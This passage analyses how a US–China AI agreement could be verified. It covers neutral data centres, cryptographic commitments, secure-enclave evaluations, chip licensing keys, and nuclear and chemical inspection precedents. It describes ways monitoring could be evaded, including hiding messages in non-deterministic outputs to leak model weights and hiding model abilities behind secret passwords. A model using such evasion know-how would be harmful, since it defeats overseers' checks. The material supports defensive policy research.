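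The easiest objection to answer is that private and non-profit verifiers have no legal power of their own. Classification societies have none either, but flag states authorise them and ships cannot trade without their certificates. A treaty could likewise give a contractor's staff the same rights of entry as international inspectors, and make a refusal to admit them a breach. IAEA inspectors also depend on the consent of the state they visit, but a government may find it easier to turn away a private firm, because no other state has sent its own officials. The agreement would have to make clear that all the parties would treat such a refusal as an affront to themselves.

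Security clearance is a harder problem. Private bodies can obtain it, as American contractors on secret projects routinely do, but the government that grants clearance decides who receives it and can prosecute anyone who reveals what they saw. If an American evaluator inspected a classified cluster and reported no violations, China would have to accept that finding on even less evidence than the public received about Anthropic. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese evaluator at a secret Chinese site. The two governments would need an information barrier that both trusted.

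A verifier's nationality affects its staff, funding and legal obligations. An American court can order an American non-profit to hand over documents, and the US government can forbid it to share technology with China. According to its website, METR belongs to a consortium run by a US government agency, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. These ties are useful for its work, but they would not make it look neutral to the Chinese government.

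The Oil-for-Food Programme did not always avoid this problem. Saybolt was Dutch and Cotecna Swiss, but Lloyd's Register came from Britain, one of Iraq's main adversaries. An AI secretariat could hire only firms from countries outside the rivalry, but they would face the same shortage of experts as an international inspectorate. It could instead pair an American evaluator with a Chinese one and require both to sign each report. The two might disagree and produce no finding, but each government would have an evaluator it trusted taking part.

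A state would also be a more dangerous opponent for a private evaluator than a company would. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An intelligence service that wanted Anthropic's secret training methods might find the employer of six evaluators easier to attack than Anthropic itself. If the evaluator held records from both countries, each government would have a reason to break in and to fear that the other already had.

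Private verification of a superpower has one encouraging precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. American scientists were taking measurements there by July, although the two governments had not agreed on inspections for a test ban. They could work there because the Soviet government wanted to prove it was observing a moratorium on testing, and because admitting a private group committed neither government to anything.

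When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. A private evaluator in a Chinese data centre might face similar restrictions. It could start work before any treaty, show that certain measurements were possible and build working relationships between engineers. But the host could withdraw its invitation before starting the run that the other side most wanted to see.

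## Neutral host countries and jointly checked equipment

The American seismologists at Semipalatinsk depended on their hosts because their instruments were in the Soviet Union. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by testing evidence in a third country, on equipment that both governments have inspected. Each government would then depend less on the honesty of the other's experts or of any private firm. Harack and colleagues have worked out how this might be done.

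### Fixing a record without revealing it

The scheme starts with cryptographic commitments made in the prover's own data centre. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work out the file from the string. A Chinese laboratory could therefore send Washington the strings for its training code, data and logs without disclosing the files themselves. When the laboratory later produced the files for testing, a computer could recalculate the strings to show whether the files had been altered since the laboratory sent them.

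If a file had only a few possible contents, such as "yes" or "no", the verifier could calculate the string for each one and see which matched. The prover can prevent this by first adding a long random number to the file.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. Commitments therefore have to come from equipment that monitors the work as it happens. Harack and colleagues propose two options. The first is confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data encrypted during processing and produces a signed statement of what software is running. The second is a set of recording devices in the data centre's network, which save the full traffic for the prover and send the verifier only commitments. If an agreement required both, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems.

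The verifier could check a random sample of records instead of every one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. Random checks do not reveal work that nobody recorded, so inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypassed the recorders.

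### Testing the record on neutral ground

A neutral data centre is a computing facility that a third country or an international institution controls, and that both the prover and the verifier inspect and monitor. Nothing goes in or out unless both agree. If a Chinese laboratory had declared a large training run, the check would work like this:

1. Inspectors from both governments examine the hardware in the laboratory's data centre and in the neutral one, and install sensors that would reveal tampering.
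2. The laboratory carries out the run and keeps the full records. The equipment sends commitments to both governments.
3. The laboratory sends encrypted records to the neutral data centre, and the United States sends encrypted tests.
4. Computers there recalculate the commitments. A mismatch means that the laboratory has sent different records from the ones it made during the run.
5. The tests run on the genuine records. They might repeat part of the training to see whether it gives the same intermediate results, and add up the operations.
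6. Both governments receive the result, and the computers delete the records in a way that both can confirm.

The US government would learn whether the run matched its declaration, but not how the laboratory trained its model. The Chinese government would not see the details of the tests, which a laboratory might otherwise use to prepare a model to pass them.

Harack and colleagues also describe an optional lock. The equipment encrypts the finished model with one key from each government, and the laboratory cannot use the model until the verifier releases its key after the tests. The lock would suit an agreement that required approval before a model could be used, but the American-Chinese rule does not require such approval.

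The scheme works only for rules that software can check against digital records. It also works less well for models that use the internet while running, because data can enter and leave through that connection.

### What engineers can build now

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They thought work on a neutral data centre could start immediately, but were unsure whether anyone could make one secure enough. They knew of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a state with skilled hackers, and monitoring a data centre for verification gives attackers more ways in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both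 sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say even small clusters of this kind still need to be built.

Part of the scheme now works on a small scale. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without showing the model to the evaluators or the questions to Google. The questions came from the engineering consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. The model and the questions were encrypted and sent to a secure enclave, a protected computing environment on an Nvidia H100 chip, which returned only overall scores to the evaluators.

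The method also lets each side hide some of its code from the other. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This partly solves the problem, left open by Harack and colleagues, of how a prover can be sure that a secret test is not a spying tool. A test designed to spy might still leak information through its score, so a pass or fail result is safer than a number with many decimal places.

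Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is trustworthy only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. That may be acceptable to an American non-profit, but a Chinese government testing an American model would have to consider that the US government could order Google and Nvidia to help it cheat. If the test moved to a neutral site, Google would no longer control the building, but Nvidia would still have made the chip and vouched for its secret keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that attackers may be able to extract secrets from such chips by measuring their power use or timing.

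Inspectors can't fully check a chip that will later be used, because no known method can examine its tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. They could instead destroy and examine a random sample. A sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including a flawed chip if a tenth of the chips had a hidden flaw that the examination could recognise, but only a 3% chance if one in a thousand did. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ways to check chips during design and production and found that none was sufficient alone.

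Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network recorder that does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each government supplies some of the processors, and passive splitters in the optical fibre give the other government a copy of what those processors send. When the device needs random numbers, each government commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither government can control the result. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware.

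The largest remaining leak in this design is through the AI's answers. Repeating an AI computation doesn't always give identical output, so the checking software has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition is already possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, so operators could shrink the leak by logging those conditions.

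### Choosing a host

Small countries already store sensitive data abroad under diplomatic protection. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, Estonia signed the first "data embassy" agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks exposed its dependence on digital services. Copies of its land, population and business registers are now kept in a Luxembourg data centre, with protection similar to an embassy's. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. These arrangements show that a host can legally commit not to enter a computing facility on its territory. But Estonia needed protection only from Luxembourg and outside attackers, whereas the two countries using a neutral data centre would also need protection from each other.

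Switzerland is an obvious candidate for a neutral host. Its officials already promote the country as a home for digital embassies, citing its neutrality, stability and privacy laws, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*. Singapore is another candidate, since American and Chinese AI companies are both opening offices there (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). Business ties with both sides give a host a reason to stay on good terms with both, but they also let either side put pressure on the host by threatening to cut those ties.

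*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States and concludes that a country does not secure digital sovereignty by building data centres at home if foreign organisations operate them. A site in neutral Switzerland with an American cloud operator would therefore do little to reassure Beijing. The two governments would have to examine the operator, the maintenance contracts and the suppliers as well as the host country's foreign policy.

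An international institution could run the site instead, with staff rules like those that protected UNMOVIC's inspectors from individual governments. It would still need land, electricity and visas from some country, so it could supplement a neutral host but not replace one. The third possibility is to have several sites in different countries, so that tests could move if one host closed its site or came under pressure from Washington or Beijing. But each extra site would need its own inspections and guards, and sending the same secrets to every site would give spies more chances to steal them. It would probably be safer to use one site for each test and keep the others ready but empty.

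### Would hosting give a country power?

Harack and colleagues argue that, apart from the risk to the information inside, a neutral data centre gives its host little diplomatic or military power. They add that with several sites, no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its own down.

The argument is strong for the rule on training runs. If Switzerland closed the only site, laboratories in both countries could carry on training, because the rule doesn't make them wait for a test result. The commitments would still exist, and another site could test the same records later if the laboratories had kept them. The closure would delay verification, which might worry both governments, but Switzerland would gain nothing of value from it.

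It is weaker if the agreement uses the optional lock, because a laboratory could then have a finished model it could not use until the neutral site reopened. In a close race, a delay of a few weeks might matter a great deal. The host would have leverage over both governments, at least until they could move the tests elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues also suggest that states might eventually place large amounts of their computing power in neutral countries, for training and running AI as well as for verification. A state that abandoned the agreement would risk losing those chips, which would make its promise to comply more believable. But the host country could seize the chips or cut off their electricity, and its power over a state would grow with the amount of computing power the state placed there.

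Even at a small site, the host decides who enters the country and can listen for signals coming from the building. Each government might therefore reserve the right to erase or destroy the site's memory without asking the other. That would protect its secrets from a raid if the mechanism worked quickly enough, but it would also let a government that expected a bad result ruin the test.

### Who holds the keys to the chips?

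Some proposals would go beyond checking records and prevent chips from running without a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which many small security circuits on each chip check that a licence carries a genuine digital signature. The chip also generates a random number for each licence, so the chip's owner cannot reuse an old licence. Whoever holds the signing key can decide whether the chip works.

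If the prover held the key, China would license its own laboratories while the United States watched every licence it issued. China could leave the agreement at any time and keep using its chips, which would make the agreement easier both to sign and to abandon. If the verifier held the key, China would lose the use of its chips if it left, but the United States could refuse licences during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The two governments could each hold the key to the other's chips, an arrangement that Harack and colleagues liken to mutual nuclear deterrence. It would be balanced only if both relied about equally on licensed chips.

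The alternative is to divide the key among a group that votes on each licence. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries hold one share each. If a licence needs all five shares, nobody can approve a run without the others knowing, but each holder has a veto. Harack and colleagues point out that destroying any one of the five shares would also stop all future licences. Requiring fewer shares removes each holder's veto but allows some holders to overrule others. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each holder is unable to respond 5% of the time, independently of the others.

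| Shares needed | Refusals that block a licence | Holders who could be overruled | Chance that absences alone block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | None | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% |

If a licence needed four shares, Washington could block a Chinese run only with the help of one of the three neutral countries. If it needed three, the neutral countries could license a run that both Washington and Beijing opposed. The two powers would probably not accept either arrangement, and might insist that every licence include both of their shares and one neutral share. Each would then have a veto again, and a serious quarrel could stop licensed chips in both countries once their current licences expired.

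The rule on training runs doesn't need licences. If the two governments wanted them anyway, they could have the system issue one automatically for every valid declaration and deal with objections afterwards.

### What nuclear inspectors tried first

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with warheads. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes an information barrier as a layer of electronics or software that hides the secret measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says a good test must accept real warheads, reject fakes and not reveal secrets. According to the same paper, fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

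Both sides also have to trust the barrier. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) distinguishes authentication, in which the inspector checks that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it, from certification, in which the host checks that it is safe and does not leak secrets. Each check gives the side doing it an opportunity to tamper. Under New START, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between visits.

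The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted the agency to be able to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, even though the details of the plutonium parts were secret. Engineers developed equipment that measured the radiation from a closed container and used red and green lights to show whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The partners also drafted a model legal agreement. They ended the initiative in 2002, and neither government put secret material under the system.

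A Russian laboratory later completed one version of the equipment and demonstrated it to Russian and American specialists in Sarov in 2009. It had an open mode that displayed all the data from unclassified plutonium, so inspectors could watch the instrument work before relying on its lights. By then, the main obstacle was probably that neither government wanted an agreement enough to conclude one.

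Britain and Norway started a project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. Britain must not help other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, so Norwegian inspectors had to do the job without learning how a warhead worked. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and British experts playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's plutonium. Norwegians acted as the inspectors in a second exercise, held at a British weapons site in 2010.

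Britain and Norway also designed an information barrier, using a radiation detector and simple electronics that both could examine. The United States and Sweden joined them in a wider partnership in 2015. The British-Norwegian project never verified the dismantling of a real warhead, but it showed that inspectors from a country with no nuclear weapons programme could help design and test the equipment. This is encouraging for an AI agreement that might have to recruit inspectors from countries without leading laboratories. But Britain and Norway are close allies, so the project provides little evidence about whether rivals could cooperate in the same way.

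Some nuclear engineers now avoid modern electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an analogue information barrier, built partly because inspectors cannot fully examine modern digital chips. It could distinguish highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake without revealing anything else about the isotopes. The design is less flexible than a digital one, because engineers have to physically change its circuits to measure something else. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could use equally simple circuits in power meters and door sensors, but repeating part of a large training run requires advanced chips that nobody can fully inspect.

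### The work that people would still do

Inspectors would have to keep returning after the first examination of a data centre, because operators constantly repair their hardware and each repair is a chance to tamper with it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from published failure rates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A restart would fix some of them, but if even a quarter needed someone to open a cabinet, inspectors would have to watch 24 repairs a day at that site.

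People would also have to write the tests. An ordinary test can miss an ability that a developer has hidden behind a secret password. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, warns that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing some tests in full, so that each government can compare the other's secret tests against them and judge whether those tests measure what they should.

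If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, the two governments might let a human assessor look at the records. Because an assessor's memory can't be erased like a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years. They would report only a yes or a no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside the building.

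Finally, someone has to choose how large a difference the checking software will tolerate when it repeats part of a training run. A very small tolerance would wrongly flag some honest laboratories, while a larger one would give a dishonest laboratory more room to hide something. The number of questions also affects how much the checks reveal. One answer about whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations reveals very little, but ten yes-or-no answers with different thresholds could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. Engineers can calculate these effects, but the two governments would have to agree on the settings. If one government wrote the test and chose the settings alone, the neutral building would give the other little protection against a biased finding.

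## Who judges a violation and who acts on it

Tests in a neutral data centre might show that a Chinese laboratory's records do not match the commitments it sent earlier. The laboratory may have hidden a training run, or a technician may have restored the wrong backup. Somebody has to decide which explanation is right and how to respond.

A technical finding is a statement of what the evidence shows, for example that two weeks of activity on 100,000 chips do not appear in any declaration. A judgement of non-compliance is a decision that the accused state has broken the agreement. A response is what other governments then do, from a private protest to sanctions. Inspectors' independence protects only the finding, because governments have kept the judgement and the response for themselves in every major arms-control agreement.

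### Four ways to divide the work

| | Who makes the finding | Who judges it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency's inspectors | A board of 35 states | The UN Security Council, and states on their own |
| OPCW | The organisation's inspectors and approved laboratories | A council of 41 states and the full membership | The membership can suspend a state's rights; the Security Council can do more |
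| Nuclear test-ban organisation | A worldwide sensor network and its analysts | Each member state | Each member state, and the Security Council |
| American-Russian nuclear treaties | Each state's inspectors and intelligence agencies | Each state, after talks in a joint commission | Each state |

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the board has considerable discretion over what counts as reportable and how long to wait before reporting it. The Security Council can then order sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. The OPCW works similarly, except that its members can impose a modest penalty themselves.

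The test-ban organisation in Vienna collects evidence of nuclear tests, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 leaves member states to judge whether a country has tested a bomb. Although the treaty has not entered into force, the organisation already runs most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts send every member the raw data and a list of events, flagging those that look natural. The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments drew their own conclusions, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

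Under this system, no board can delay or suppress a finding, and a small country can check a large one's accusation against the same data. But no one issues an official verdict, so an accused government can keep disputing what the data mean.

The American-Russian treaties had no outside body to judge violations. Wasil and colleagues describe a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts that discussed complaints in private and could decide only by consensus. This process settled the disputes that arose under the first START treaty. Under New START, the commission last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying, partly because Russia would not attend the commission's meetings. The United States could make that judgement alone, but it had no higher body to appeal to.

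### Iran and the IAEA

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA investigated and found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Its board declared Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the group's announcement. Russia and China voted for the referral. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused.

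The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal between Iran and six powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons need, and to give inspectors much wider access. In return, the sanctions would end. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. If they didn't settle it, a commission of eight participants had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together.

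The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. The Trump administration objected mainly to the deal's terms, which it said restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could detect secret work. Iran kept to the limits at first, reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened, and stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal in February 2021.

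The IAEA had spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran non-compliant for failing to do so. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The timing gave Iran a reason to connect the vote to the attack, but it does not show that the vote caused the attack, because Israel must have planned such a large operation well beforehand.

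The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran then suspended cooperation under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Some inspectors returned that August. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and in November a team visited several sites, including a research reactor in Tehran, according to Daily Sabah's *IAEA inspectors return to Iranian nuclear sites* (2025). Iran did not let anyone into the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

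The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times. It did so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, almost 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant. Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that they also joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis. When Grossi briefed the Security Council in October, both countries voted against putting the matter on the agenda, but they lost 11 to 2 because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. They could still veto any sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

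The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026. The first referral led to sanctions because Russia and China supported it. The second is unlikely to, although the IAEA knows less about Iran's uranium now than it did in 2006.

By late 2026 the only Iranian nuclear facility open to inspectors was the power plant at Bushehr. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of this remains at one site but cannot check. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first attacks. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that remote monitoring has revealed no attempt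 to rebuild the damaged sites, but that Grossi told the Security Council nothing replaces access.

### Is Iran's charge of bias fair?

Iranian officials have accused Grossi of siding with Israel and accused the agency of "politically influenced reporting". One hardline newspaper called for his execution. Austria put him under round-the-clock protection after its intelligence services learned of a threat linked to Iran, according to The Media Line's *UN Nuclear Inspectors Return to Iran*.

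Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* that Iran's enemies attacked its facilities, disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. This is a reasonable complaint about the dispute over bombed sites, but it does not explain the finding of June 2025, which came before the attacks and concerned much older uranium traces.

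*Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that Gharibabadi also suggested in November 2026 that the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. Iran has offered no evidence of such a motive. Even so, an honest inspection report on a damaged enrichment plant would help anyone planning to bomb it again, and Iraq's experience with UNSCOM shows that inspection teams can leak information. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation has since gone further, saying that the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (The Jewish Press, 2026), an editorial strongly hostile to Iran. That demand would require inspectors to take a political position in exchange for access, and either answer would damage their neutrality.

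These complaints show how a response can damage later verification, though none shows that the agency's measurements were wrong. A Chinese official who read that a state under suspicion lost its facilities to air strikes a day after an adverse vote might conclude that an inspectorate's list of Chinese data centres was a target list. But Iran is an extreme case. Grossi said in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) that the IAEA reached conclusions about 179 states in 2025.

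### Syria and the Russian veto

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people near Damascus. The United States and Russia had pressed it to give up its chemical arsenal, and its agreement averted Western military strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

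At first, the OPCW's inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but they had no authority to name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to do that, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017, and late that year Russia vetoed resolutions to extend the investigation.

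The OPCW's members then bypassed the Security Council by voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The team set up to do this concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state before.

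The members could make this judgement because no state has a veto in the OPCW. But they could not impose UN economic sanctions, and losing its OPCW vote probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival with Russian help. The sites opened to inspectors only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors now have a permanent presence in Syria and can visit suspected sites and interview witnesses, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July the members restored Syria's vote. The inspectors had been right to distrust Syria's declaration, but the change of government did far more than their findings to end the violation.

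### The investigation of Russia that the OPCW has not opened

Russia's suspected use of tear gas in Ukraine is a harder case for the OPCW because Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans its use in war. In May 2024 the OPCW called the allegations "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. Ukraine then asked for help investigating an attack on a trench that September. Two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in the soil beside it. The OPCW's team had no mandate to assign blame, as Swissinfo's *Tear gas used on Ukraine battlefield, chemical weapons agency finds* reported.

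Ukraine connected the grenade to Russian forces two years later. Its investigation, which the OPCW assisted, drew on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping the grenade, according to Quell (2026), *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the methods met its standards, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. It said it had also asked the OPCW for technical help in July 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

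The OPCW has still not opened its own investigation into who was responsible in Ukraine, and the team that named Syria's air force has a mandate only for Syria. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. They already believed the Ukrainian report, but they had good reason to want this because Ukraine is at war with Russia, and neutral governments may discount its conclusion even if its methods are sound.

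The United States and Britain imposed sanctions of their own on Russia, and in November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 uses of such chemicals since 2022, so these penalties have evidently not been enough.

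An accused state can also deny that the verifier has jurisdiction. In February 2026 Britain told the OPCW that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin. The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения* reports that Russia answered that toxins fall under the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspectorate. Russia's argument is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals of any origin and lists ricin, a plant toxin, by name. A government accused of an undeclared training run could similarly claim that its chips were only serving users or refining an old model. The agreement would have to specify in advance which of these activities it covers.

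### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on that member's territory, but no state has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspection. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

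Andersson Sundén and colleagues observed that governments are reluctant to confront a great power's ally. Governments also hold back because an accuser has to name the site, which tells the suspect what foreign intelligence has discovered and may compromise the source. An accusation also invites a challenge in return.

The visit may also find nothing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival is cheating at a certain site, and inspectors find proof in half the cases where cheating has occurred. The government has a 35% chance of obtaining proof. If the inspectors find none, the chance that the rival is cheating is still 54%, but the rival can cite the inspectors' report against anyone who repeats the accusation. A government with strong secret evidence may therefore prefer to keep it secret and act alone.

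States have also used less hostile ways to get inspectors to a site. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria, and Ukraine asked for help on its own territory. Neither route would work for a secret cluster in a country that denied having one. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many.

### Could anyone decide before a training run ended?

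In the earlier satellite example, a site with 100,000 chips reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The written deadlines in existing agreements would mostly fit within that period, but governments have taken longer than that to reach a judgement.

| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Vote to cancel a chemical challenge inspection (never used) | 12 hours |
| Vote on an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty (not yet in force) | 4 days |
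| Settling a dispute over access under the 2015 Iran deal | Up to 24 days |
| Return of UN sanctions after a complaint under the Iran deal | 30 days |
| From the IAEA board's 2025 finding on Iran to its report to the Security Council | Almost 15 months |
| From the 2017 attacks in Syria to the loss of its vote | About 4 years |

A laboratory could complete 15 such runs in a row in the time the IAEA's board took to refer Iran. Even if a dispute began on the same day as the run, the 24-day limit would leave only five days to act before the run ended. Delay would also do more harm than it did in Iran, because computation leaves fewer traces than uranium.

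Some verifiers would get a finding to someone able to act on it faster than others. The table below uses the example of a suspected undeclared run in China. The times are rough guesses.

| Who finds it | Route to a decision | Time | Who could block or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | Analysts brief the president | Days | Nobody in China, but other countries may doubt secret evidence |
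| Joint secretariat | Both governments get the data and discuss them in a commission | Days for the data; no limit for a joint judgement | Either government |
| International inspectorate | Inspectors report to a board, which may go to the Security Council | Weeks to years | A majority on the board, then any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Chinese national agency | Officials report to their own government | Days | The Chinese government |
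| Private evaluator | Staff publish or report to whoever hired them | Weeks | The laboratory, through redactions or loss of access |
| Neutral data centre | Both governments receive the test result together | Days after the records arrive | The laboratory or its government, by withholding records |

A slow judgement harms the American-Chinese rule less than it would harm many other agreements, because the rule is only meant to give warning. If a joint secretariat sent both governments its data every day, as the test-ban organisation does, Washington would have its warning before any commission met and could start preparing while diplomats argued over whether China had broken the agreement.

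A limit on training would be different, because a violator would already have the model if the judgement came after a forbidden run had finished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training as well as dangerous research. The coalition would need the power to stop a run on suspicion, and so would have to accept that some of those interruptions would be mistakes.

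### When the accused is the United States or China

The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, and the UN Charter does not require a state to abstain from voting on sanctions against itself. A joint commission that worked by consensus would also give each of them a veto. No official body could therefore penalize either country without its consent. Their new dialogue and incident channel do not change this, because they have no means of enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

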